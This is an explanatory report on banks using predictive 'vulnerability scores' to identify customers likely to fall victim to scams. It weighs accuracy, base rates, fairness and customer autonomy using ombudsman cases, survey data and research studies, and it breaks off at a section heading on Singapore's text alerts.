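# AI that profiles likely victims in order to protect them: accuracy, fairness and autonomy

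## What is protective profiling, and who does it?

Protective profiling means using data about people to predict who is likely to become a victim, in order to protect them. The harm may be fraud, violence or manipulation, and the protection may range from a warning on a phone screen to a refusal to move someone's money. Protective profiling differs from profiling likely offenders because the person profiled has done nothing wrong, and whoever interferes claims to do so for that person's sake. This report deals mainly with fraud against bank customers, because a bank can see and stop each payment before the money leaves.

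On a Friday in January 2025, a New Zealander phoned his bank and told it to pay NZ$500,000 for gold. He immediately sent the signed instructions the bank asked for, but it held the payment. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer’s instructions over fraud concerns* (2026), which calls him Antonio, says the bank did so because the sum was large, gold is a risky purchase, and he had been scammed a week earlier. He rang several times over the weekend for an explanation. On Monday the bank told him what evidence it wanted, and he sent it. On Tuesday, having heard nothing, he paid by another route. Exchange rates had moved by then, and the gold cost him $5,000 more. The scheme found that the bank had the right to wait but had been slow and had explained itself badly. Antonio settled for $1,500.

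### The person and the payment

The size of the transfer and the risks of gold would have counted against any customer making the same payment, but the previous week's scam is a fact about Antonio, and it could count against whatever he tries to pay for next.

A transaction score estimates how likely a single payment or event is to be fraudulent. A large midnight transfer to an account opened yesterday might score 0.9. A vulnerability score instead estimates how likely a person is to fall victim, so someone whom scammers have already deceived once might score 0.2 for the coming year. The transaction score is no longer needed once the payment goes through or fails, while the vulnerability score stays with the customer.

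Scoring payments works fairly well against unauthorised fraud, in which a thief pays with somebody else's card or password. The thief's phone, location or shopping habits tend to differ from the customer's, and a model can detect the difference. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports that the industry stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way in 2025 (*Annual Fraud Report 2026*, 2026).

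In an authorised payment scam, a criminal deceives the victim into making the payment, so the phone and fingerprint used are the victim's own. UK Finance put losses from these scams at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% on the year before, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell 5% to £703.4 million. There are far fewer authorised cases, but the average loss is much larger, at about £2,300 compared with about £180 for an unauthorised case.

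Some authorised scams can still be detected from the payment. If a criminal poses as a house-buyer's solicitor and sends new account details, checking the payee's name against the account may expose the switch. Fake investments and romances are harder to detect because the victim pays the person they mean to pay, so the name matches. Victims also trust that person, so they click through the warnings, and the first payments are often small, which makes the later, larger ones look less unusual. Losses from scams of this sort, in which the intended payee is the criminal, rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million, about three quarters of all authorised losses.

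A decision from Jersey shows how information about a customer can make otherwise unremarkable payments suspicious. *Ombudsman Final Decision*, issued by the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman (CIFO) in June 2026, concerns a father, Mr S, who sent about £24,000 to a romance scammer between February and April 2025. In late February his daughter told HSBC's fraud department what she suspected and pointed to payments with the reference "Alice". On 4 March the bank's security system flagged a £350 payment, which HSBC cancelled when Mr S failed to confirm it. But the system had assessed that payment in isolation, and others went through. The March payments were for a few hundred pounds at most. The ombudsman, Mike Ingram, wrote that without the daughter's call he might have found nothing suspicious in them. Given the call, he held that HSBC should have done more, and ordered it to refund every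 "Alice" payment from 1 March onwards.

Banks also have a financial incentive to identify likely victims. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains that since October 2024 UK payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised scams, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the liability, so a bank can now lose money when it overlooks a victim. Kamlesh Harry of the software vendor Nasdaq Verafin, writing for UK Finance (2026), concludes that understanding customers' behaviour now matters as much as spotting criminal anomalies. Harry's employer sells tools for this, but the Jersey case suggests the same conclusion.

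### Who does the profiling

Banks profile their customers using account histories and reports from branch staff and relatives. Fraud-software vendors such as BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin sell banks models that examine how a customer behaves during a banking session and where the money is going. British police forces notify banks of customers whose circumstances make them vulnerable to fraud; UK Finance counted 741 such notices in 2025, with 32 of 45 forces taking part. Employers rate how likely staff are to fall for fraudulent emails, often by sending them simulated ones. Online services use age and behaviour to decide which accounts, especially teenagers', need warnings or tighter settings.

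Criminals also profile likely victims. FedPayments Improvement's *Anyone Can be a Victim*, on a US Federal Reserve site about payments, reports that they look for loneliness, grief, isolation from family and signs of wealth. Research meant to protect people looks at much the same traits. *Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* (2026) reviews studies that tie a higher risk of fraud to loneliness, negative life events and low self-control, and notes that these studies typically do not combine such findings into one score comparable across populations.

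### Counting hits and misses

Any score needs a cut-off above which the institution acts, and there are standard ways to describe the resulting mistakes. Suppose scammers will deceive 40 out of 1,000 customers in the coming year. A model flags 100 of the 1,000, including 20 of the 40 who will be deceived.

- The *base rate* is the share of a group that falls victim in a given period: here 40 in 1,000, or 4%.
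- The *detection rate* is the share of real future victims whom the model flags: 20 of 40, or 50%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of people who would not have been victims but whom the model flags anyway: 80 of 960, or about 8%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged people who really would have been victims: 20 of 100, or 20%.

The model has both a low false positive rate (8%) and low precision (20%) because people who would have come to no harm outnumber future victims by 24 to 1. Wrongly flagging even 8% of the larger group produces about four false flags for every correct one.

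Estimates of the base rate differ by source. The *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), interviewed 17,950 adults, and 3.7% said they had authorised a payment in the past year that turned out to be a scam. The *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), from the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found 73 such victims among 1,012 people over about nine months, or 7%. Banks record far fewer cases. UK Finance logged 231,474 confirmed cases in 2024, roughly one for every 230 adults. Small losses probably explain much of the gap. In the PSR survey, 60% of victims had lost less than £200, and only 56% had told their bank.

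### Who counts as vulnerable

This field uses "vulnerable" in three conflicting senses. The traditional sense covers whole groups, such as old or disabled people. It is easy to apply, but *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* explains that in medical research the label stereotypes people, is hard to lose, and often leads to protecting them by excluding them from the study.

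Age on its own is a weak guide to who is likely to fall victim to fraud. Most people would name older people first, but the evidence is mixed. The FCA found that 16% of people aged 75 and over had experienced fraud or a scam in the past year, against 11% of those aged 18 to 24. For authorised scams alone, the PSR found that victims were more likely to be younger, male and urban than adults in general. However, the PSR's survey used an online panel, which will have missed many of the oldest people, and it counted victims rather than the amounts they lost.

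The regulator's own meaning is broader. A vulnerable customer, in the FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), is someone "especially susceptible to harm" because of their personal circumstances, particularly when a firm does not take enough care. The guidance treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk on which every customer has a place, and names four drivers that move people along it:

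- health, such as a disability or cognitive impairment;
- life events, such as bereavement or job loss;
- resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb a financial or emotional shock;
- capability, meaning financial knowledge, confidence with money, digital skills and the like.

The FCA estimates that, by this standard, 49% of UK adults, or 26.4 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in 2024. The share was 53% among those aged 18 to 24 and 44% among those aged 75 and over. But the figure for the oldest group had fallen 14 percentage points in two years, partly because the FCA changed how it weights its sample for internet use.

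A definition that covers half the country makes a poor targeting rule. The FCA found that 16% of people with any characteristic of vulnerability had experienced fraud in the past year, against 12% of people with none. Suppose a bank flagged customers on these characteristics and nothing else. The FCA's percentages are enough to work out roughly how it would do:

| Flag everyone with | Share of adults flagged | Precision | Detection rate | False positive rate |
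|---|---|---|---|---|
| any characteristic | 49% | 16% | 56% | 48% |
| low resilience | 26% | 18% | 33% | 25% |
| a recent negative life event | 20% | 22% | 31% | 18% |
| low capability | 17% | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| poor health or a progressive condition | 9% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Flagging customers at random would give a detection rate and a false positive rate both equal to the share flagged. The full definition is only slightly better than random, and low capability is hardly better at all. Poor health and recent life events do better, but each misses most victims.

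These numbers are rough. They cover every kind of fraud, including card theft, where the victim's character may matter little, so the drivers could predict authorised scams better than the table suggests. But the FCA asked about fraud and circumstances in the same interview, and some people will have had low savings because of the fraud.

The FCA wrote the definition to get vulnerable customers outcomes as good as everyone else's, and a broad definition suits that aim. A bank can write clearer letters for half its customers, but it cannot telephone that many before they make a payment. The FCA reviewed the guidance in *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances* and left the text unchanged.

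Philosophers and legal theorists supply the remaining meaning, and they disagree about it. In *What Vulnerability Theory Is and Is Not*, the American legal theorist Martha Fineman rejects ranking people by vulnerability. She argues that everyone has a body that can fail and depends on others who can let them down, so vulnerability is universal and constant, and nobody has more of it than anybody else. In her view, people differ in their resilience, which they get from families, employers, markets and the law. Fineman had already proposed the idea in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) as an alternative to equality law's focus on discrimination against defined groups.

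On this view, a vulnerability score measures the wrong thing because it assesses individuals rather than institutions. Fineman does not discuss bank transfers, but the approach seems to favour safeguards that cover everyone, such as a short delay on all large payments to new payees. Many people may tolerate such a delay, since 83% of UK adults told the PSR that they would accept slight delays in exchange for security.

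Florencia Luna, an Argentine bioethicist, compares how vulnerable people are without treating vulnerability as a fixed label. In Luna's example, which *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells, being a woman does not in itself make someone vulnerable. Living in a country that restricts reproductive rights does, and she is more vulnerable if she is also poor and cannot read. Luna calls these conditions layers. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* describes a layer as a disposition that raises the risk of harm in a particular context and causes harm when something triggers it. A widower might have savings, live alone and own a new smartphone, and come to no harm until a friendly stranger writes to him. Removing one layer, perhaps by getting a neighbour to visit, lowers his risk even though his age and bereavement have not changed.

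Luna's account also answers a complaint that applies to Fineman and, to a degree, to the FCA. *A queer feminist posthuman framework for bioethics* says that using the word too broadly makes it "too nebulous to be meaningful". Anyone who describes vulnerability in layers has to say what the person is vulnerable to, and in which circumstances. This meaning fits a predictive model best of the three, since a score can rise after a death in the family and fall again later. But to produce such a score, the bank would have to know about the death, the empty house and the stranger.

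### Two worries

One worry is that a model that predicts fraud will tend to delay payments more for groups that experience more fraud. The FCA found that 22% of Black adults had experienced fraud in the past year, compared with 14% of white adults.

The other is loss of control over one's own affairs. Mr S, whose daughter rang HSBC, still had mental capacity and had asked his daughters to stay out of his finances. He denied that anyone was deceiving him, and the CIFO ombudsman treated the denial as typical of romance scams. But a customer who was not being deceived would deny it too. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4793439*, a UK decision from 2024, a man tried to send £10,000 to a charity that he had paid before. Ulster Bank questioned him by telephone, decided that he was probably the victim of a scam, and refused to make the payment. The bank was wrong, but he lost his complaint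 because its terms allowed it to act on a reasonable suspicion. The customer in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5159074* was just as sure of himself, but he was being scammed. When two banks declined his payments and told him that his investment was a scam, he answered that he knew what he was doing and would pay some other way.

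## How is a vulnerability score built, and how well does it predict?

To build a vulnerability score, a bank starts with customers whose histories it knows. It marks the ones whom scammers deceived, gathers what it knew about every customer beforehand, and fits a statistical model that gives higher scores to people who resemble the victims. Then it picks a cut-off and acts on everyone above it. The modelling is fairly standard, and who ends up above the cut-off depends at least as much on what the bank chooses to predict and which victims it knows about.

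### Choosing what to predict

A bank could try to predict whether a customer will fall for a scam in the coming year, how much the customer will lose, or whether the customer will report a scam. Reports are the easiest to work with because the bank already has them on file.

Figures from Singapore show how much the choice matters. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) counts 16,821 scam cases in the first half of the year, with losses of about S$410.6 million. In 80.8% of cases the victims made the transfers themselves. Multiplying each age group's share of victims by its average loss gives the amount that the group loses for every 100 victims of all ages:

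| Age | Share of victims | Average loss | Group's loss per 100 victims | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and under | 6.6% | S$2,336 | S$15,000 | 1% |
| 20 to 29 | 21.8% | S$7,498 | S$163,000 | 8% |
| 30 to 49 | 36.0% | S$17,000 | S$612,000 | 29% |
| 50 to 64 | 21.1% | S$32,879 | S$694,000 | 33% |
| 65 and over | 14.4% | S$42,347 | S$610,000 | 29% |

People aged 30 to 49 outnumber people aged 65 and over among victims by two and a half to one, yet the two groups lose almost the same amount in total. People aged 50 to 64 lose the most, and they fit neither the stereotype of the frail pensioner nor that of the careless youth. These figures are shares of victims, not rates per resident, so they do not show which age group is at highest risk. But if a bank switches its model from predicting scams to predicting losses, each victim aged 65 or over will count about two and a half times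 as much as one aged 30 to 49, and the model will flag more older people.

The main type of scam also depends on whether one counts cases or losses. Online shopping scams were the most common in Singapore, at 23% of cases (including 605 involving Pokémon cards), but made up only 2% of losses. Investment scams were 13% of cases and 41% of losses. If a bank wants to protect people's retirement savings but trains its model on scams of every kind, the model will be good at finding likely victims of common scams that account for little of the money lost.

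A model that predicts the amount lost can change a good deal when a single case enters or leaves the sample, because a few huge cases dominate the total. In Singapore, the median loss was S$1,350 and the mean about S$24,400, and one victim accounted for about S$2.1 million of the S$3.9 million lost to social media impersonation. Such a model will also rank rich customers above poor ones because the rich have more to lose, although a small loss can hurt a poor customer more.

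Losses also rise with age in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that losses reported to it by people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, largely because of losses above $100,000. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that the FTC's median loss for 2024 was $1,000 for people in their 70s and about $417 for people in their 20s. Medians leave out the effect of the very large losses, which is probably one reason the gap looks smaller than Singapore's.

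### Who gets scammed

The mixed British evidence on age is typical. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, write that research has reached no consensus on whether older people fall for scams more often. Some of the disagreement probably arises because becoming a victim takes two steps, being reached by a scammer and then paying.

In *Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a 2015 survey of 36,202 Chinese households to study encountering fraud separately from losing money to it. About 59% had encountered fraud in the past year, and 6% of those had lost money. Younger people were more likely to encounter fraud, but among people who had encountered it, those who lost money were older on average than those who did not. Households with more assets and income encountered more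 fraud but were no more likely to lose money once they had encountered it.

Scammers' preferences may also affect who becomes a victim. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* describes an experiment in which researchers used automated personas to bait online scammers, who preferred to engage with the persona of an older widow. It also cites a study that followed fraud victims for 20 years and found that older ones were more likely to fall victim again.

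A vulnerability score may measure how often scammers contact a person, how easily that person gives in, or a mixture of the two. If scammers buy a new list of telephone numbers, the people they contact can change within weeks, and a model that mostly measures contact will go out of date.

### Missing and mistaken labels

The bank next has to label its past customers as victims or non-victims, and its records contain errors of both kinds.

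Some of the recorded victims are not scam victims. Americans can complain about financial firms to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which files some complaints under "fraud or scam". *Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning* (2024) used large language models with three prompts to classify 2,569 of these complaints, counting a complaint as a scam only if all three answers agreed. Of these, 1,333 (52%) met that test, and a manual check of 133 of them found that 97% were scams. The method had missed 16% of scams in an earlier test set, so the true share is probably nearer 60%. About two in five complaints would still be about something else, and a bank that trained a scam model on the whole category would be training it to recognise those too.

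Victims who don't report are a bigger problem. ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* cites an FTC estimate that people aged 60 and over actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion that year. On that estimate, victims reported between 3% and 24% of the money lost.

Under-reporting distorts the model's ranking of customers because some victims are much less likely to report than others. If all victims were equally likely to report, the model would underestimate everyone's risk but still rank customers in roughly the right order. Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity*, point out that people whose mental capacity is declining are both more vulnerable to fraud and less able to recognise it. A man who never realises that his new friend is a scammer is recorded as a non-victim, and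 the model will then give lower scores to customers like him.

Using fraud reports as labels can also misclassify people who spotted a scam as victims. Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* charts the reports that people in Illinois made to the FTC in 2025. Among those who reported, 41.5% of people aged 19 and under had lost money, with a median loss of $129, compared with 16.0% of people aged 80 and over, with a median loss of $1,500. Most of the oldest people who reported a fraud had therefore lost nothing, and a bank that treated every report as a case of victimisation would treat the caution it wants to encourage as a sign of vulnerability. These figures cover one state, and people who report may differ from people who don't.

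Blocking scams can also make later scores less accurate. If a bank blocks a scam payment, the customer doesn't become a victim, so next year's model may treat similar customers as safe. A bank can avoid this by recording attempted scams as well as completed ones.

### What goes into the score

NICE Actimize's *Identify Scam Vulnerabilities With IFM* is a datasheet for a product that gives each bank customer a "scam vulnerability score". The score combines information about the customer's life events, resilience, capability and behaviour. Behaviour here means whether the customer's transactions depart from their normal pattern. The other three categories are also drivers of vulnerability in the FCA's guidance, but the score leaves out the FCA's fourth driver, health. The FCA's survey showed that low capability on its own is a poor guide to who becomes a fraud victim.

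The product also uses what the company calls supporting attributes, including number of dependents, subpoenas and citizenship status. The datasheet does not explain how a subpoena, a court order to give evidence or hand over documents, bears on the risk of falling for a scam. A little evidence supports using something like citizenship. In the Chinese survey, the most informative input for predicting who encounters fraud was the type of household registration, which Xu and colleagues used to identify migrants. But that concerns migration within China, and registration type predicted exposure to fraud, whereas NICE Actimize wants to predict who will fall for it.

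Past victimisation is easier to justify as an input. NICE Actimize says its own research found that fraud victims were more likely to be scammed later, and it adds past scams and attempted scams on the customer's accounts to the score. Antonio's bank in New Zealand reasoned the same way when it held his payment for gold. One side effect is that a scam raises a customer's score only if the customer reports it.

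*A 7-Step Enterprise Fraud Framework to Redefine Scam Prevention*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, describes a similar approach. A bank continuously updates a profile of each customer, using payments and other events from every channel the customer uses, and then sorts customers into personas. One example is people who trade cryptocurrency and have plenty of money to invest, who may be particularly susceptible to investment scams. FICO adds that a bank needs to check all this against local privacy rules.

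Neither document gives a detection rate, a false positive rate or a precision for the score it describes. A bank could ask for these figures before buying, but the public, including the people the bank scores, cannot judge from either document whether the product works. FICO's *Stopping Scams with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* reports that a different product, which scores payments, identifies on average 24 times as many scams as a traditional fraud score. Traditional fraud scores are a weak baseline because they are designed to detect thieves using other people's accounts. The multiple also means little without a false positive rate, because any score will find more scams if it flags more payments.

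### An open formula

An academic alternative, the Social Cyber Vulnerability Index (SCVI), is open to inspection. *Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* gives the formula:

SCVI = α × IVI + β × ASI, where α + β = 1

The individual vulnerability index (IVI) covers a person's awareness of scams, online habits, psychology and past experience. The attack severity index (ASI) covers how often scammers try, how much harm they do and how convincing they are. Each component runs from 0 to 5. The researchers calculated the index for 4,596 American adults from a survey that AARP commissioned in January 2020. They averaged seven sub-scores to get the IVI and three to get the ASI.

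In the validation, people who had not been victims clustered near a score of 1, while a large group of victims scored around 4.8. However, these scores already include past victimization. Someone who says they have lost money to a romance scam gets the maximum 5 points for that reply, and the reply counts three times: under past experience, under the harm that scammers do, and under how convincing scammers are. An index built this way will separate past victims from everyone else even if it cannot predict new ones. A fair test would score people first and then wait to see whom scammers deceived, but the researchers had only a single survey.

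Two further checks add little evidence that the scores are accurate. The researchers changed the weights at random 10,000 times and found the scores fairly stable, but a stable score can still be wrong. They also compared the SCVI with a standard scale for software flaws and an index of how well communities cope with disasters, but neither was designed to predict who falls for a scam.

At least one entry in the scoring table contradicts the rule in the main text and may be a misprint. It gives 5 points of vulnerability to people who correctly say that caller ID does not reliably show where a call comes from, and none to people who trust it.

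The SCVI is highest for people aged 18 to 24, at 4.14, and lowest for those aged 65 and over, at 2.63, partly because going online every day scores 5 points and never going online scores none. A bank that adopted the index would concentrate on young customers, but in Singapore's figures other age groups account for most of the money lost.

The researchers also tried to infer vulnerability from language. They used software to count words suggesting confidence, emotion or scepticism in 450 posts from a Reddit forum about scams. A bank could use speech analytics to look for similar cues in customers' phone calls, without a questionnaire. The Reddit analysis only weakly supports this approach, because everyone in the sample was already writing about scams.

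A bank might well want evidence about its customers' character. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* compares fraud victims with other people and finds that more gullible people had higher odds of having been victims, while people more disposed to seek the truth had lower odds. But all the confirmed victims in the study were students, and the researchers measured these traits with questionnaires. A bank has payment records instead, which may not reveal similar traits.

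### What ten years of bank records show

The largest study of such records seems encouraging at first. Trendl and colleagues, several of whom work for Lloyds Banking Group, looked for early signs that customers were losing the ability to manage their money. In England, people can sign a power of attorney, which lets someone they trust take over their finances if they lose mental capacity. When that person registers it with the bank, the bank asks about the customer's condition. The researchers identified 16,742 customers whose attorneys had reported a loss of financial capacity and examined their records from the ten years before registration.

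The researchers matched each of these customers with three others who had no such marker, giving 50,226 controls. They matched on age, gender, income, number of transactions, neighbourhood deprivation and registration date. Each control was given a random substitute for the registration date. The average customer was about 73 at the start of the ten years. The researchers then compared the groups on 344 indicators, made up of 303 types of transaction and 41 other measures such as logins, overdrafts and lost cards.

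The table shows roughly when the groups began to differ. The examples cover the five years before registration, and the percentage points refer to the share of customers with at least one such transaction.

| Years before registration | Change relative to the control group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | More spending on charity, insurance and household bills | Gas and electricity: up 5.1 points |
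| 9 | Less borrowing and everyday spending | Mobile phones: down 7.6 points |
| 8 | More support, less travel | Attendance allowance: up 29.8 points; hotels: down 9.6 points |
| 7 | Less spending on hobbies | Gardening: down 7.9 points |
| 6 | Less spending on self-care | Clothing: down 9.1 points |
| 4 | Less contact with the bank and less account management | Online banking: 1.0 fewer logins a month |
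| 2 | More financial errors | PIN resets: 0.002 more a month |

Some of the differences already existed at the start of the ten years, so the changes may begin even earlier. In American research, credit and wealth records also show losses up to six years before a dementia diagnosis, the health economist Lauren Nicholas explains in *Could Your Bank Account Reveal Dementia Before Diagnosis?* (Whittaker, 2026). Financial assets such as shares and savings, which need active management, shrink before homes and cars do.

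These are differences between groups, but a bank has to decide about one customer at a time. Suppose that 20% of the control group bought no clothes in five years, against 29% of the customers who lost capacity, and that 2% of a bank's older customers will lose capacity in the next five years. These figures are invented, except for the nine-point gap. If the bank flagged every older customer who bought no clothes, then out of 10,000 it would find 58 of the 200 who will lose capacity, along with 1,960 who won't. A flagged customer would have a 2.9% chance of losing capacity, compared with 2% for older customers in general.

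With tens of thousands of people in the study, a gap can be statistically significant and still be almost useless for assessing an individual. The biggest gap, in attendance allowance, would be more useful, but the British government pays that benefit to people who need help with personal care, so anyone who receives it has already told the authorities that something is wrong.

A model that combined many indicators might do much better than any one of them. Trendl and colleagues do not report how well such a model identifies individuals, which was not the purpose of their study. They also counted backwards from the date each attorney had registered, whereas a bank using such a model on a live account would not know when, or whether, an attorney will register. A customer who has stopped paying for hotels may be two years from losing capacity, or may have stopped for an unrelated reason, such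 as buying a caravan.

The outcome is also different, because a model trained on this marker would predict cognitive decline and only indirectly scams. The customers who lost capacity did report more fraud, but only by 0.0003 reports a month, or roughly one extra report a year for every 280 customers. Under-reporting probably hides a larger difference. Fraud reports then jumped in the month of registration, either because a fraud had prompted the family to act or because the attorney gained access to the account and discovered an earlier fraud. The model would also give the bank a guess about which customers were developing dementia, which someone could misuse.

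### Published tests of prediction

Researchers usually summarise how well a score ranks people with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen future victim has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-victim. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper test. It used data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. In 2018, some participants answered six questions about how aware and how vulnerable they felt in money matters, which gave each person a score from 6 to 18. In 2022, the survey asked whether they had been victims of fraud. The researchers excluded anyone whose fraud predated 2018. Of the 304 people who remained, 19 had since become victims.

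Their model is a logistic regression, so each extra point on the scale multiplies a person's odds of fraud by the same amount, in this case 1.62. If someone with a 4% risk scored three points higher, their risk would be about 15%. Age, sex, race, education and income made no detectable difference.

The AUC was 0.70. When the researchers flagged the third of people with the highest scores, they caught 12 of the 19 victims, a detection rate of 63%. They also flagged 84 of the 285 others, a false positive rate of 29%. Precision was about 13%, twice the base rate of 6.25%.

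The result is promising for six questions, but it is based on only 19 victims, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to over 80%. The fraud question was also vague enough that some people may have counted failed attempts. A bank would have to ask its customers the six questions, since the answers are not in its records. Nicholas warns that people in early cognitive decline often become overconfident about money. If so, the customers who most need protection might give the most reassuring answers.

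Results from financial and demographic data are weaker. Xu and colleagues gave a machine-learning model 150 facts about each Chinese household. It reached an AUC of 0.675 for identifying which households encounter fraud, but only 0.577 for identifying which of those lose money. Its precision on the second task was 58%, but the researchers had balanced the data so that half the households were victims. In the original data, only 6% of the households that encountered fraud lost money. With that share of victims and the same detection and false positive rates, precision would be about 8%. The survey collected the 150 facts after the fraud had happened, so the model was not strictly predicting it.

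*Predicting Fraud Victimization Using Classical Machine Learning* (Lokanan and Liu, 2021) reports a higher accuracy, 83.66%, for victims of investment fraud in Canada. Its data came from disciplinary cases against financial advisers, and 289 of the 383 investors were victims, so labelling every investor a victim would have been 75% accurate. The researchers then added synthetic non-victims to even out the groups. Their inputs included the size of the investor's loss and the investor's relationship with the offender, neither of which a bank can know before the fraud. The study may help show which clients crooked advisers exploit, but its accuracy figure does not apply to ordinary bank customers.

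There is also no agreed test that would let researchers pool their results. Ho, Ece and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond*, found 96 measures in 154 articles, and two thirds of the measures had been used only once.

Scores for payments can do much better, at least in simulation. A model trained on data from *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, reached an AUC of about 0.95 for transfers that victims made to scammers. The history of the receiving account was among the best predictors. Real criminals would probably be harder to catch than simulated ones, which follow rules that programmers wrote. The advantage is still plausible because a payment has a recipient to investigate, whereas a vulnerability score has to predict fraud by a scammer who may not have contacted the person yet.

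### Setting the cut-off

Even a score much better than any of these would flag mostly people who would not be deceived. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers and scammers deceive 0.5% of them in a year. The bank's model flags 60% of those victims and 5% of everyone else. These figures are illustrative, although 0.5% is close to the one in 230 that British banks record.

Of the bank's 1 million customers, 5,000 will become victims, and the model flags 3,000 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 995,000 customers, which is 49,750 people. Precision is 3,000 out of 52,750, or 5.7%, so about 17 of every 18 people flagged would not have become victims. The model misses the other 2,000 victims.

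In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate:

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Because *b* is so small, the share of flagged customers who would become victims depends mainly on the false positive rate. For that share to reach half at the same detection rate, the model could flag only 0.3% of non-victims instead of 5%.

The bank can raise precision by moving the cut-off, but it then finds fewer victims. The next table assumes that the scores of victims and of non-victims follow bell curves of the same width, which gives the model in the example an AUC of about 0.91. The last row shows a model with an AUC of 0.70, the figure Leguizamon and colleagues found.

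| Model and cut-off | False positive rate | Detection rate | Victims found | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC 0.91, strict | 1% | 33% | 1,670 | 9,950 | 14% |
| AUC 0.91, middle | 5% | 60% | 3,000 | 49,750 | 5.7% |
| AUC 0.91, loose | 20% | 85% | 4,270 | 199,000 | 2.1% |
| AUC 0.70, middle | 5% | 18% | 920 | 49,750 | 1.8% |

The precision a bank needs depends on what it does to the people it flags. A precision of 5.7% may be fine for sending someone a leaflet, but it would be a poor reason to freeze their account. If each victim lost £2,300, the average for an authorised scam in Britain, the customers flagged at the middle cut-off would lose an average of about £130 each over the year. On financial grounds alone, it would be worth spending at most that much to protect each of them, even if the protection always worked. The same cut-off can also produce different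 error rates for different groups of customers, which an overall figure does not show.

A vulnerability score with low precision can still be useful. The flagged customers in the example are 11 times as likely as the average customer to fall victim, and a bank can combine that information with what it knows about a payment. FICO describes this as using susceptibility to "amplify" a transaction score. Suppose a transfer has a 2% chance of being a scam, judging by the payment alone. If the customer scores above the middle cut-off, the odds rise twelvefold (60% divided by 5%), and the probability becomes about 20%. If the customer scores below it, the probability falls to just under 1%. The bank might reasonably telephone the first customer and let an identical payment from the second go through.

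That calculation assumes the two scores use separate evidence, which they often don't. NICE Actimize counts unusual transactions towards the vulnerability score. If the same unusual transaction raises both scores, multiplying them counts it twice, and the true probability will be lower than 20%.

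## What happens to a customer who is flagged, and does it prevent losses?

Once a score crosses the cut-off, the bank or broker can watch the account, show a warning, have staff ask questions, call someone the customer trusts, hold the payment or refuse it. The stricter responses probably stop more scam payments, but they also do more harm when the payment is genuine.

| Response | Who decides | How long it lasts | How the customer can contest it |
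|---|---|---|---|
| Silent monitoring | Software | Indefinitely | Hardly at all, since the customer rarely knows about it |
| Tailored warning | Usually software | Seconds | By ignoring it |
| Questions from staff | Branch staff or a fraud team | Minutes to days | By answering them |
| Call to a trusted contact | Fraud or compliance staff | A call or two | By changing the contact in advance |
| Hold | Fraud or compliance staff, sometimes software | Days to months | By sending evidence, complaining, or going to a regulator or court |
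| Refusal | Fraud or compliance staff, sometimes software | Permanently, for that payment | By complaining to the bank, then to an ombudsman or court |

### Watching and warning

*Your bank's AI just blocked your payment* (The Conversation, 2026), by a former data scientist in financial services, explains that a bank's software scores a card payment in under 200 milliseconds and blocks it or sends it for review if the score is too high. Otherwise, the payment goes through.

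Monitoring prevents losses only if someone acts on it. *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a survey in which 70% of American financial institutions used behavioural analytics and 61% used machine learning or other AI. The same article covers a $390,000 lawsuit alleging that employees of PNC, an American bank, missed warning signs during two transactions on consecutive days. Better software would be of limited use to a bank whose staff missed such signs.

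Warnings are cheap to send, and some experimental evidence supports them. *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on people whom fraudsters had already deceived, which makes it a small test of protective profiling. Some participants were warned about a particular scam and others about a different one. Two or four weeks later, a researcher who had worked in telemarketing phoned them and pitched a mock version of the first scam. Both warnings made people less likely to accept outright. The warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but its effect was weaker after four weeks than after two.

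Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) found similar fading in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, which used hypothetical investment offers to test short online lessons. The lessons helped for at least three months if people got a reminder, but the effect had faded by six months.

These results favour specific warnings close to the time of payment, which banks are well placed to give. But in both experiments the offer came from a stranger. Someone who has spent three months talking to "Alice" has a reason to distrust the bank rather than her, and she may have told them to expect the bank's warning.

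### Singapore's text alerts

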